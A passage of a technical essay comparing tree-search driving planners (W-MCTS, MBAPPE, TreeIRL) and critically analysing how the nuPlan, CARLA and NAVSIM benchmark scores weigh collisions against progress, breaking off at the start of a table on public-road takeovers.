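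A second version, W-MCTS, allows for errors in the model by adding a safety margin of ε₀ / ((1 − α)√N) to the estimated CVaR. Its theorem holds with 95 per cent confidence only if the constant ε₀ is at least 1.36. After 400 visits the margin is then 0.68, on a scale where the worst possible cost is 1, so hardly any action could meet the cost limit. The margin also shrinks with every simulated visit. This suits errors from having too few samples, but if the simulator's drivers always yield and real ones don't, more simulation won't correct the error.

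Zhang and colleagues tested their planners in simulated traffic, among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model. Over 30 runs per setting, W-MCTS had an average cost of 0.15 on a highway, 0.18 at an intersection and 0.16 at a roundabout, compared with 0.57 to 0.59 for plain MCTS. It also earned about twice the reward. The cost combines crashes with lesser faults such as leaving the lane, so these figures are not collision rates. The reward combines speed with staying in the lane, but it adds almost no information, because average reward and average cost add up to between 0.98 and 1.00 for all seven planners in all four settings. The experiment therefore can't show how much speed a planner gives up to reduce its worst outcomes.

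## One score for safety and progress: MBAPPE on the nuPlan benchmark

A cost limit keeps safety separate from speed, whereas public benchmarks for driving planners combine the two in a single score, which lets researchers rank planners that drove through the same scenarios. Many designers of tree-search planners test them only in their own simulators, so those planners are never ranked this way. *MBAPPE* (Chekroun, Gilles and colleagues, 2023) tests its planner on the nuPlan benchmark, which Motional built from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore.

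### A search built around a forecast

MBAPPE first uses a neural network to forecast the paths of the ego vehicle and every nearby road user. It then searches for a better path for the ego vehicle, keeping the other road users on their forecast paths whatever the ego vehicle does.

Each action combines one of 13 accelerations with one of 13 steering angles, which makes 169 actions. Continuity limits reduce this number by allowing an action to differ from the one before it by at most 0.15 metres per second squared in acceleration and 0.75 degrees in steering. These limits apply within the tree and also between the car's last action and the first action of a new tree. The search picks a new action once per simulated second but moves the car in steps of a tenth of a second. If the limits apply to each tenth-of-a-second step, at most 21 of the 169 actions remain at each node.

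MBAPPE scores each new node in the search directly, without rollouts, and gives up to 1 point for progress. It deducts 5 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, 2 for hitting an object, 1 for leaving the drivable area and 0.5 for leaving the route, plus smaller amounts for straying from the centre of the lane. The collision penalty is so low that, if each node covers one second, driving at the speed limit for six seconds and then crashing scores 1 point, while standing still for eight seconds scores 0. The search can usually find something better than either, such as slowing down in time.

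The search selects actions with the PUCT formula, as on the lane-free highway, but without the separate bonus for rarely tried actions:

Q(s,a) + 2 · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

The prior P(s,a), which favours likely actions, has two parts. One favours holding speed with the wheels straight. The other follows the network's forecast for the ego vehicle, but only for the first second. Planning with 256 iterations takes about 0.15 seconds on an ordinary processor.

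### How nuPlan scores a drive

A nuPlan scenario lasts up to 15 seconds. The nuPlan (2023) documentation defines its score as a product of four multipliers and a weighted average:

m_collision · m_area · m_direction · m_progress · (5T + 5P + 4S + 2C) / 16.

T is 1 if the projected time to collision stays above 0.95 seconds and 0 otherwise. P is the distance covered along the route, divided by the human driver's distance and capped at 1. S falls as the car exceeds the speed limit, and reaches 0 if the car averages 5 miles per hour over it. C is 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning stay within limits set for comfort, and 0 otherwise. A car that brakes harder than 4.05 metres per second squared to avoid a crash gets a C of 0, which takes 12.5 points out of 100 off its score in that scenario.

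The multipliers cover serious failures:

| Multiplier | Falls to 0.5 | Falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | One at-fault collision with an object, such as a cone | Any at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, or several with objects |
| Drivable area | – | A corner of the car is more than 0.3 metres outside |
| Direction | More than 2 metres against the traffic within a second | More than 6 metres |
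| Progress | – | Less than 20 per cent of the human driver's distance |

The car is at fault if it hits something stationary, if its front bumper hits a moving road user, or if it has a side collision while not fully inside one lane. If another vehicle hits it from behind or while it is standing still, the score does not change. The simulator records how violent each impact was, but this does not affect the score, so a light touch at walking pace lowers the score as much as a fatal crash. Staying parked when the human drove off lowers it by the same amount.

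### MBAPPE's results

Chekroun and colleagues tested MBAPPE on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenarios of 14 types. The other road users followed their recorded paths (log replay). The team tried MBAPPE with two forecasting networks, Urban Driver and GameFormer.

| Planner | Collisions | Left drivable area | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver alone | 34% | 26% | 96% | 47 |
| IDM | 12% | 6% | 95% | 76 |
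| GameFormer with numerical optimization | 6% | 4% | 98% | 84 |
| MBAPPE with Urban Driver | 5% | 2% | 96% | 86 |
| MBAPPE with GameFormer | 3% | 2% | 98% | 90 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 2% | 0% | 99% | 93 |

Comparing the two GameFormer planners is the fairest test of tree search, because they share a forecasting model and differ in how they turn its forecast into a path. Tree search reduced the number of scenarios with a collision from about 67 to about 34, a far larger drop than chance would explain.

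PDM-Hybrid did better than MBAPPE on every measure in Chekroun and colleagues' table, although they call MBAPPE's performance state-of-the-art. A preliminary version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan Challenge (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023, *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*). Its core, PDM-Closed, simulates only 15 candidates, which follow the lane at five target speeds and three sideways offsets, and picks the best. Since 15 candidates beat 256 iterations of tree search, most of these scenarios probably call for little more than following the lane at a sensible speed.

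The next table shows MBAPPE with Urban Driver and some of its parts removed.

| Prior | Continuity limits | Collisions | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both | 6% | 31% | 26 |
| Network's forecast only | Both | 11% | 88% | 65 |
| Straight ahead only | Both | 6% | 95% | 82 |
| Both parts | None | 7% | 95% | 79 |
| Both parts | Within the tree only | 8% | 94% | 82 |
| Both parts | Between trees only | 8% | 96% | 82 |
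| Both parts | Both | 5% | 96% | 86 |

The simple preference for driving straight ahead matters far more than the learned one. This is surprising, because Chekroun and colleagues made both preferences so weak that the search explores almost uniformly. Perhaps even a slight preference determines which untried actions the search tests first, and 256 iterations are too few to test many of the others.

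With no prior, the car had no more collisions than with the straight-ahead prior, but it covered less than a third of the human's distance. The two versions would have tied on collision rate alone, but their combined scores differed by 56 points, probably because many of the slow runs fell below the 20 per cent minimum.

### nuPlan in 2026

In *Mosaic*, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) combined PDM-Closed with a learned planner, FlowDrive\*. At every step, a shared check rejects any path predicted to lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds. The car follows the better of the remaining paths, or brakes at 8 metres per second squared if none remains. The table gives their results on Val14 and on interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenarios with crashed cars, roadworks and jaywalkers.

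| Planner | Val14, log replay | Val14, reactive traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | 93.53 | 80.32 | 14.76 |
| IDM | 75.60 | 77.33 | 31.20 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 82.38 | 24.71 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| FlowDrive\* | 94.81 | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| Mosaic | 95.56 | 94.18 | 54.10 |

MBAPPE's score of 90 is now well behind the top scores. In November 2026, *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* reported the same score, 90.0, for a textbook method that picks from a fixed grid of paths along the route.

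Chekroun and colleagues tested only with log replay, reasoning that reactive traffic gives largely the same results. That is true of PDM-Closed, but the learned Diffusion Planner scores more than seven points lower in reactive traffic.

Planners have little room left to improve on Val14. *AGENTS-LLM* (2025) already described PDM-Closed's score on it as saturated, and Mosaic now scores higher than the recorded human driver. Le Large and colleagues examined Mosaic's 16 remaining at-fault collisions and judged ten unavoidable for any planner. Five of those scenarios began in a collision or just before an inevitable one, and the other five contained false or unstable detections in the recording. In two more collisions, the other road user caused the crash but the fault rule counted it against the ego vehicle. The other four came from the planner's simple forecast and noisy detections. Harder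 scenarios still separate planners clearly. According to *ExecDiffuser* (2026), PDM-Closed falls from 92.84 on Val14 to 65.08 on nuPlan's hard test set, both with log replay.

### Two collisions against seven points of progress

Suppose planner A has an at-fault collision with another vehicle in 2 of 100 scenarios and makes 96 per cent progress in the other 98. Planner B never collides and makes 89 per cent progress. Both get full marks for everything else.

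A: 0.98 × (11 + 5 × 0.96) / 16 = 0.968

B: 1.00 × (11 + 5 × 0.89) / 16 = 0.966

A scores 96.8 out of 100 and B scores 96.6, so the planner that crashes ranks higher. The scenarios last at most 25 minutes in total, so A crashes at least once every 12.5 minutes on average. If both planners also lose the same marks for comfort or speeding, A's lead grows.

The result depends on how driving direction enters the formula. nuPlan's table gives it a weight of 5, but the accompanying text uses it as a multiplier, as do Dauner and colleagues and *PC-Diffuser* (2026). If it were averaged in with a weight of 5 instead, B would score higher, at 97.4 to 97.1.

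Each additional percentage point of progress adds 0.31 points to the score, and a collision in one scenario out of 100 lowers it by about one point. A planner can therefore make up for each crash with roughly three more percentage points of progress. B would outscore A if it reached 89.7 per cent progress, or if A crashed a third time. A crash lowers the score so little because a scenario can't score less than zero. If each crash counted as −11 out of 100 instead of 0, B would score slightly higher than A.

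Such reversals also happen in real tests. When Le Large and colleagues switched off Mosaic's safety check, it had 40 at-fault collisions and scored 92.82 in reactive traffic. PDM-Closed with the check had 17 collisions and scored 92.37. If the two were equally safe, a split as uneven as 40 to 17 would occur less than 1 per cent of the time, so the planner with the higher score was clearly more dangerous.

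*Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) reports a similar case. Its planner scored about one point higher than Diffusion Planner for avoiding collisions, but 1.7 points lower for progress and 1.3 points lower overall. At the weight given to progress, the lower progress score accounts for only about 0.5 points of the overall difference, so more of its runs may have fallen below the minimum progress.

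### Collisions and slow driving in CARLA and NAVSIM

CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, has a public leaderboard on which cars drive whole routes. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* multiplies the percentage of the route completed by

1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ),

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is their coefficient. The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle and 0.60 for a fixed object. A car that finishes the route after hitting one vehicle scores 59, and after hitting two it scores 42.

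Until March 2025, each infraction multiplied the score by a fixed factor. CARLA's organizers changed this because participants had found that they could score higher by stopping partway through a route. The CARLA RAI Challenge's *RAI Leaderboard* gives the old factor for hitting a vehicle as 0.60. Suppose a car hits one vehicle in every fifth of the route.

| Route completed | Collisions | Older score | Current score |
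|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| 40% | 2 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| 60% | 3 | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| 80% | 4 | 10.4 | 21.1 |
| 100% | 5 | 7.8 | 22.2 |

This car scored highest under the older rule by stopping after two-fifths of the route, but the current rule raises its score if it drives on, even though it keeps crashing.

NAVSIM tests a single four-second plan from each starting point, which takes little compute. *The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS)* defines its current score. The score uses multipliers for at-fault collisions, drivable area, direction and red lights, and weights of 5 for time to collision, 5 for progress and 2 each for comfort, lane keeping and consistency between successive plans. These weights also sum to 16, so in a single stage planner A would beat planner B by the same margin as on nuPlan.

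A second stage starts from several positions near the end of the first plan, to test whether the planner can recover from its own deviations. The final score is the product of the two stages' results (*Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster*, 2026). NAVSIM waives a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the recording, for example by crossing into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle.

| Event | nuPlan | CARLA 2.1 | NAVSIM v2 |
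|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits another vehicle and is at fault | Scenario scores 0 | Route score × 0.59 | Stage scores 0 |
| Car hits one fixed object | Score × 0.5 | Route score × 0.63 | Score × 0.5 |
| Car drives slowly | Loses up to 5/16, or everything below 20% of the human's progress | Adds up to 0.4 to the penalty sum at each quarter of the route | Loses up to 5/16 |
| Another vehicle runs into the back of the car | No penalty | Route score × 0.59 | No penalty |

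CARLA's published rules classify collisions by what the car hit and make no exception for crashes that others caused. A planner therefore can't avoid a penalty by pulling out and letting somebody run into it, but the rules also penalize a car that had no way to escape.

The scores differ most in how they penalize slow driving. A car that stays put while the human drives away scores 0 on nuPlan. On NAVSIM, the same car could score up to 69 points in one stage, since there is no minimum progress. NAVSIM also measures progress against PDM-Closed instead of the human, according to *FPD-Drive* (2026). On CARLA, a car that received the maximum penalty for slowness at all four checks would score 38, while one that kept up with traffic but hit a pedestrian would score 50.

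### Ranking planners and reporting the parts

A competition needs a winner, and separate measures often don't produce one. Pareto curves can't rank two planners when each is better on one measure, and with nine or ten measures nearly every designer can claim to lead on something. Agreed weights also prevent designers from looking at the results first and then choosing the measures that make their planner look good. A combined score can expose a planner that avoids trouble by hardly moving, as it did with MBAPPE without a prior.

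Benchmark designers have to choose the weights in a score. *nuReasoning* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives half the weighted average to similarity with a human driver's path, which the nuPlan score leaves out, and neither choice is based on a measurement of harm.

A more serious objection arises when designers build planners to maximize the score. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, using the first version of NAVSIM, which did not score driving direction. They constructed 42 pairs of paths that matched on everything the score measured, but one path in each pair ran against the traffic for an average of 8.8 metres. The two paths in each pair received practically identical scores.

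Training a planner to raise its score can also make other aspects of its driving worse. Training by trial and error raised the score of the smaller version of the ReCogDrive planner from 0.863 to 0.905, but it complied less with driving direction and its planned headings became more than three times as jittery. Another planner, NoRD, improved on most measures, so this decline is not inevitable.

Search can exploit a score without any training. Zhu and colleagues also studied TOAD, which searches for high-scoring paths while the car drives. The candidates with the highest predicted scores had higher official scores too, but more of them went the wrong way. A tree search whose reward copies a benchmark runs the same risk, and more iterations could increase it.

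Adding the missing measures helps, but an overall score can still hide large changes in its components. On NAVSIM's second version, the same training raised ReCogDrive's first-stage score for staying on the road from 0.83 to 0.91 and cut its score for consistent plans from 0.76 to 0.33. The overall score barely changed, from 0.278 to 0.270.

Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the underlying measurements and reporting progress together with the safety conditions that govern it. Progress needs that context because a crash also sets it to zero in NAVSIM's first version. NoRD's reported progress rose mainly because more of its plans passed the safety conditions, even though the plans became slower and shorter.

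*nuPlan-R* (2025) adds two figures to the nuPlan score: the share of scenarios with a score above zero, and the share in which every core measure exceeds 0.5. Planner B would get 100 per cent on both, and planner A would get 98. A benchmark could also rank only those planners whose collision rate is below a stated limit, which would keep the single number for ranking without letting progress offset crashes.

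Such a limit requires many more than 100 scenarios. If planners A and B were equally safe and had two collisions between them, one planner would have both collisions half the time. Printing the collision counts beside the score at least shows readers how few crashes a ranking is based on.

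## TreeIRL in simulated Las Vegas traffic

Tomov and colleagues published TreeIRL, Motional's planner, in September 2025. They tested it in the nuPlan simulator and reported fifteen separate measures instead of the combined nuPlan score, because a single number can hide serious weaknesses. The separate measures still hid a serious weakness in the tree search alone, which had a collision in about 1 per cent of 7,051 scenarios but in 31 per cent of the 134 hardest cut-ins.

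### The search proposes and a scorer chooses

TreeIRL's search proposes 100 speed profiles, whereas most tree-search planners pick a single next action. The car follows the centre of its lane, so the candidates differ only in speed. A neural network trained on human driving then picks one of them. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring from people's behaviour what reward they seem to be pursuing.

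With five jerk values (−2 to 2 metres per second cubed) at each half-second step, three full levels of the tree contain 155 nodes and four contain 780. If spread evenly, 400 iterations explore only about the first two seconds of the eight-second horizon. The planner then collects the first 100 branch ends, going through the most-visited branches first. IDM, a car-following formula, extends each one to eight seconds, so the search sets only the start of a typical profile.

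Going through the tree in this order keeps the candidates similar. When every inner node has five branches, about four-fifths of all nodes are leaves. If one first move receives more than a third of the iterations, all 100 candidates may begin with it. Tomov and colleagues describe this as a division of labour, in which the search determines the general behaviour, such as slowing down, and the scorer determines how gradually the car does it.

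They trained the scorer on 1,360 hours of expert driving. For each recorded moment, the correct answer is the candidate closest to what the human did, leaving out any that would hit another road user. The network gives candidate i a score zᵢ, which corresponds to a probability of

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Three candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would have probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Training raises the probability of the correct candidate. Errors in the first seconds count more than later ones, partly because nobody can predict when a light will turn green. On the road, the car follows the candidate with the highest score.

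### DriveIRL and its safety filter

TreeIRL was developed from DriveIRL, an older Motional planner that uses the same kind of scorer but generates its candidate trajectories by fixed rules. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022), DriveIRL generated 50 to 150 candidates at a time, with constant accelerations from −5 to 1.5 metres per second squared. The version Tomov and colleagues tested generates candidates that aim for preset distances ahead. In most situations, the majority of these candidates accelerate or brake far too much.

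DriveIRL-Safe adds a filter that removes dangerous candidates before scoring. In the 2022 version, the filter assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared, while the self-driving car follows the candidate for one second and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. The filter rejects the candidate if the gap drops below 1.5 metres.

This is a demanding test. If both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, a candidate that holds its speed needs a gap of about 35 metres to pass the test. When another car cuts in 15 metres ahead at the same speed, a candidate must start braking at about 2.5 metres per second squared or harder to pass. A human driver who saw that the other car wasn't slowing down would probably just ease off the accelerator.

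Phan-Minh and colleagues found that the filter reduced collisions from 0.3 to 0.1 per cent of 3,000 replayed scenarios, or from about nine to about three. The progress score fell from 0.986 to 0.971.

### What the reward weights imply

TreeIRL's search has its own reward, which Tomov and colleagues set by hand. The main costs of each step are

0.05 j² + 0.2 a² + 0.1 |v_max − v| + 10 (v − v_lead)² [if in collision] + 10 (2 − d)² [if d is under 2 metres].

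Here j is jerk, a is acceleration, v is the car's speed, v_max is the speed limit, v_lead is the speed of the car ahead and d is the gap to it. Driving within 0.5 metres per second of the limit also earns a small bonus, and other terms cover red lights and stopping in the right place. The reward is the total cost divided by −30. The table gives the cost of single items before this division.

| During one half-second step | Cost |
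|---|---|
| Driving 10 m/s below the speed limit | 1 |
| Braking at 2 m/s² | 0.8 |
| Braking at 7 m/s², the maximum | 9.8 |
| Being 1 metre behind the car ahead | 10 |
| In collision, closing at 1 m/s | 10 |
| In collision, closing at 10 m/s | 1,000 |

Before scaling and discounting, one step of collision at a closing speed of 1 metre per second carries the same penalty as ten steps, or five seconds, of driving 10 metres per second below the limit. The collision penalty grows with the square of the closing speed. Driving 10 metres per second below the limit for the whole eight-second horizon gives a penalty of 16, the same as one step of collision at 1.3 metres per second. The search will therefore give up all progress within its horizon to avoid any crash much faster than walking pace.

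Following half a metre behind another car incurs a penalty of 22.5 per step, more than touching it at 1 metre per second, because the distance penalty ends on contact. A simulated crash doesn't end the rollout either. The tests count a light touch as a full collision, so the reward doesn't match the tests in these cases.

A serious crash has almost the same effect on the search as pruning. After scaling, one step of collision at 10 metres per second carries a penalty of 33 points. The bonus for an action tried only once stays below 3 for all 400 iterations, so if the first rollout after an action ends in such a crash, the search is unlikely to try that action again. If every action is bad, the search can still return the least bad one, whereas pruning could leave it with none.

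The speed term treats driving 1 metre per second over the limit the same as driving 1 metre per second below it. This may be why the search exceeded the limit more than DriveIRL did. The search scored 0.28 and DriveIRL scored 0.12, on a scale from 0 (no violations) to 1.

### Choosing progress over caution

To tune the search, Tomov and colleagues switched off the scorer and let the car follow the first candidate. They also trained a small network by trial and error for 40 million steps and tried using it to suggest actions during selection, drive the rollouts and extend the finished branches.

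When the network suggested actions or guided the rollouts, the car tended to have fewer collisions but made less progress. A uniform prior, which treats all five jerk values alike, gave more progress and more collisions. Tomov and colleagues attribute this to the network's inputs, which cover only its own car and the one ahead. The network can't anticipate a cut-in, so it learned to be cautious all the time, whereas the search can use forecasts for the cars in neighbouring lanes.

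With a uniform prior, rollouts that follow IDM did better than rollouts at constant speed. At constant speed, the simulated car will run into any slower car ahead, which probably made many safe actions look dangerous. Performance stopped improving at about 400 iterations.

The options also differ greatly in computing time. These are times for 400 iterations and 100 candidates on one processor thread of a laptop.

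| Suggesting actions | Rollouts | Extending branches | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Network | Network | 912 |
| Uniform | Network | IDM | 569 |
| Uniform | IDM | Network | 151 |
| Network | IDM | IDM | 46 |
| Uniform | IDM | IDM | 10 |

At 15 metres per second, a car travels almost 14 metres in 912 milliseconds. Tomov and colleagues chose the configuration in the last row, although a search in which the network suggests actions and IDM does the rest takes 46 milliseconds and would also have met their limit of 100 milliseconds. They rejected the network's suggestions partly because these made the car too conservative, and they did not test the more cautious version on cut-ins.

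### How an average hides the cut-ins

The 7,051 scenarios come from about 40 hours of human driving around Las Vegas, two-thirds of it on the Strip. Almost half are ordinary driving, and in another 18 per cent the car remains stationary. The tests use log replay and count only at-fault collisions. In the table, MCTS is TreeIRL without the scorer, and progress is relative to the human driver. PBP imitates human drivers, and Gigaflow learned to drive among copies of itself.

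| Planner | All scenarios: collisions | All scenarios: progress | Hard cut-ins: collisions | Hard cut-ins: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 2% | 0.90 | – | – |
| PBP | 5% | 0.92 | – | – |
| Gigaflow | 1% | 0.89 | – | – |
| DriveIRL | 1% | 0.90 | 34% | 0.98 |
| DriveIRL-Safe | 1% | 0.89 | 16% | 0.98 |
| MCTS | 1% | 0.96 | 31% | 0.99 |
| TreeIRL | 1% | 0.92 | 19% | 0.98 |

Across all scenarios, MCTS matches the lowest collision rate and makes the most progress, so it looks like the best planner. The 134 hard cut-ins, in which a vehicle appears abruptly a short distance ahead, make up only 1.9 per cent of the scenarios. A planner that crashed in all of them and nowhere else would therefore have an overall collision rate of 2 per cent, the same as IDM.

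MCTS crashed in 41 or 42 of the hard cut-ins. Its overall collision rate rounds to 1 per cent, so it had at most 105 collisions. At least 39 per cent of them therefore happened in hard cut-ins, which made up fewer than 2 per cent of the scenarios. Its collision rate in the other scenarios was below 1 per cent, so it was more than 30 times as likely to crash in a hard cut-in.

Adding the scorer prevented about 16 of these collisions. This lowered the collision rate across all 7,051 scenarios by 0.2 percentage points, too little to show in the rounded averages. If MCTS and TreeIRL were equally safe in cut-ins, a difference this large would occur in 2 to 4 per cent of such tests. The difference of about four collisions between TreeIRL and DriveIRL-Safe could easily be due to chance.

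All four planners made almost the same progress in the cut-ins, so avoiding collisions hardly reduced the distance they covered. It did make DriveIRL-Safe's ride less comfortable, keeping within the comfort limits in 75 per cent of the cut-ins, compared with 87 per cent for TreeIRL.

The scorer's large safety improvement is surprising because its main job is to make the driving more human. One likely reason is that its training never rewards a candidate that would hit somebody. The scorer also receives information about the whole scene, while the search considers only the nearest vehicle that the forecast places within 2 metres of the car's path.

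Log replay may have caused some of the cut-in collisions. The human driver in each recording avoided a crash, so a crash was avoidable from the human's position. But MCTS was on average 6.6 metres from that position, compared with 3.3 metres for DriveIRL-Safe. If the planner's car is several metres further forward than the human's was, the replayed vehicle may move into the space the car occupies, whereas a real driver would usually notice the car.

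United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, uses models of a competent and careful driver to decide whether a crash was preventable. Starting such a model from the planner's position just before each cut-in would show how many of the 41 or 42 collisions a careful driver could have avoided from there.

### Braking that builds up slowly

The actions available to the search make a sudden cut-in harder to handle. The strongest jerk it can choose is −2 metres per second cubed, so a car that starts from a steady speed needs 3.5 seconds to reach full braking of 7 metres per second squared. Suppose another car cuts in travelling u metres per second slower. After t seconds the self-driving car has slowed by t² metres per second, so it matches the other car's speed after √u seconds. In that time the gap shrinks by ⅔u√u metres.

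| Speed difference (m/s) | Time to match speed (s) | Gap used up (m) | Gap used up with full braking at once (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 21.1 | 7.1 |

If a car that is 5 metres per second slower cuts in 10 metres ahead, the search can just avoid a collision, with 2.5 metres to spare. If the cut-in appears in the forecast a second late, the gap has shrunk to 5 metres and none of the actions available to the search can prevent a collision. Even then, a car that could brake fully at once would match the other car's speed with about 3 metres left.

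The rollouts may also cause the search to overestimate how late the car can brake. Inside a rollout, IDM sets the acceleration directly, so the simulated car can brake hard without the gradual build-up. The search may then delay braking because a hard stop two seconds later still works in the rollout, even though the real car cannot brake that sharply at that point.

These actions and rollouts could be why almost a fifth of the cut-ins still ended in a collision. They don't explain why the scorer helps, because TreeIRL and plain MCTS share them.

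### Simulating the whole system

nuPlan simulates only the planner. Before driving on public roads, Tomov and colleagues also ran 717 simulations of the complete driving system, with realistic vehicle physics. They picked the situations by hand because these had caused the car trouble in Las Vegas. Each lasted 30 seconds, again among replayed traffic.

| Planner | Front collisions | Average speed (m/s) | Rear collisions | Runs through red lights | Brake taps per run |
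|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | 5% | 8.41 | 16% | 4% | 0.18 |
| DriveIRL-Safe | 3% | 8.31 | 28% | 4% | 0.32 |
| MCTS | 4% | 8.88 | 17% | 1% | 0.27 |
| TreeIRL | 3% | 8.88 | 19% | 1% | 0.22 |

TreeIRL had the same rate of front collisions as DriveIRL-Safe and was 7 per cent faster. Its advantage over plain MCTS is uncertain. TreeIRL had 22 collisions and plain MCTS had 29, a difference of one percentage point, and a difference that large would occur in about one test out of three if the two were equally safe. Cut-ins made up only 2 per cent of these situations, too few to settle the question. The scorer's clearest benefit here is smoother braking at the same average speed.

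The results of these runs depend on both the planner and a separate program that prepares its plans for the car's controls. DriveIRL and DriveIRL-Safe used a thorough program called Lab2Car, which brought DriveIRL's average delay to 73 milliseconds, with some delays above 200. MCTS and TreeIRL used a simpler smoother. DriveIRL took 15 milliseconds with that smoother.

MCTS worked poorly with Lab2Car, the slower program. Each new search starts from the assumption that the car has carried out the previous command. If several searches in a row add more braking while Lab2Car is still processing an earlier plan, the planned braking builds up far beyond the car's actual braking. The next plan that Lab2Car processes then calls for a sudden hard brake. Tomov and colleagues suspect that this is why MCTS drove less smoothly with Lab2Car, while DriveIRL, which plans from the car's measured state, drove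 more smoothly with it.

### Hits from behind

Tomov and colleagues read rear collisions under log replay as a sign that the planner is slow. For example, suppose the human driver covered 200 metres in 20 seconds and the planner covers 92 per cent of that distance, which is TreeIRL's average on nuPlan. The self-driving car ends up 16 metres short, so a replayed car that was following the human 15 metres behind will hit it just before the scenario ends, even though the self-driving car did nothing dangerous.

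A recent experiment supports this reading. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, ran four planners that drive from sensor data through 656 episodes, once among replayed vehicles and once among vehicles that brake when something blocks them. With replay, 195 episodes ended in a collision that was not the planner's fault. Of these, 98 per cent were rear-end collisions, and only 6 per cent of those followed hard braking by the planner's car. With reactive traffic, that number fell to 9. At-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139, but the increase could be due to chance.

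However, slowness can't explain all the rear collisions in the 717 simulations. DriveIRL was almost as slow as DriveIRL-Safe but had the fewest, while DriveIRL-Safe had by far the most. DriveIRL-Safe also tapped its brakes the most, and in individual runs it stopped too soon and too abruptly. On a real street, drivers behind it would have to brake hard too, and some would hit it. Engineers who dismiss every rear collision as a product of log replay will miss this fault.

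Replacing the recorded cars with reactive ones creates other problems. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan's reactive mode, in which cars follow the centre of the lane using IDM, but pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements. These cars respond only to whatever is directly ahead. In a test on difficult nuPlan scenarios, *nuPlan-R* reports that 2.33 per cent of them collided with the planner's car, compared with 1.53 per cent of replayed cars.

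TreeIRL's search couldn't avoid even a realistic rear collision. Its state contains the car ahead but nothing behind it, so no reward makes it brake more gently when another car is following closely.

### One forecast and no steering

Because the search follows only the most likely forecast, it leaves out a cut-in even when the forecasting network puts the chance of one at 40 per cent. Tomov and colleagues suggest averaging the reward over several forecasts. At 10 milliseconds per search, the computer would have time for a few.

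The reward weights would then need to be reconsidered. One step of collision at a closing speed of 6 metres per second carries a penalty of 360, so a 1 per cent chance of it adds 3.6 to the expected penalty. Driving 2 metres per second more slowly for four seconds adds only 1.6, plus a little for the braking. A planner with these weights would slow down for every neighbouring car that had a 1 per cent chance of cutting in, which could be almost all the time on the Strip.

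The forecast doesn't change with the car's own actions, so the search also can't account for how other drivers would respond to them. If the car slows down and opens a gap, no other driver in the simulated future moves into it. The car can't steer around anything, so it can only brake when a vehicle drifts into its lane.

Adding steering would make the search much larger. Five steering choices for each jerk value would give 25 actions, so two levels of the tree would contain 650 nodes. Four hundred iterations could not fully explore even the first second. Tomov and colleagues expect planning in two dimensions to need a better guide than IDM.

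*HYPE* (Yu, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner from Mercedes-Benz that steers and takes other drivers' reactions into account. One neural network suggests three paths for the car, and another forecasts the surrounding traffic for each path. The search then runs 200 iterations per path, trying small changes in acceleration and steering. This keeps the search small, but the planner looks only three seconds ahead.

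In 200 nuPlan scenarios, TreeIRL had a collision in four with log replay and in one with reactive traffic. Without the search, the network that suggests its paths had 13 and 12. If the two were equally safe, a split as uneven as the 12 to 1 in reactive traffic would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. An earlier planner, whose forecasts also depend on the car's own plan but which picks its candidate paths from the lane centre, had five collisions in each kind of traffic. The test is good evidence for adding a search to the network but little evidence for this particular method, because the difference between five and one could easily be chance.

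## TreeIRL on public roads

In the simulations of the full driving system, TreeIRL, plain MCTS and DriveIRL-Safe all had front collisions in 3 or 4 per cent of runs, a difference too small to rank them. Tomov and colleagues then installed these three planners and DriveIRL in Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars and drove them 536 miles around Las Vegas, including the Strip and downtown. They believe nobody had tested an MCTS planner on public roads before. An experienced safety driver was ready to take control, and a test engineer monitored the system.

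### What a takeover measures

Tomov and colleagues count safety takeovers, which are all the times the safety driver took control because the car was behaving unsafely. Collision counts would not show which planner is safer, because an alert driver takes over before a collision can happen. Even a planner that would otherwise crash every ten miles would finish with no collisions.

A takeover depends on one person's judgement that something is about to go wrong, so a nervous driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, even with the same planner. Takeovers are also a poor measure of the danger of being hit from behind, since a safety driver can rarely prevent that by braking. The test team separately flagged slow or uncomfortable driving by hand, and Tomov and colleagues calculated hard braking from the cars' logs. They do not report hiding from the team which planner was driving, so expectations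 may have influenced the judgements.

### Takeovers and slow driving

Tomov and colleagues publish the miles driven and the miles per event, and dividing the first by the second gives the number of events. The 95 per cent ranges in the table assume that takeovers are independent.

| Planner | Miles | Safety takeovers | Miles per takeover | 95% range | Slow-driving events | Miles per slow-driving event |
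|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
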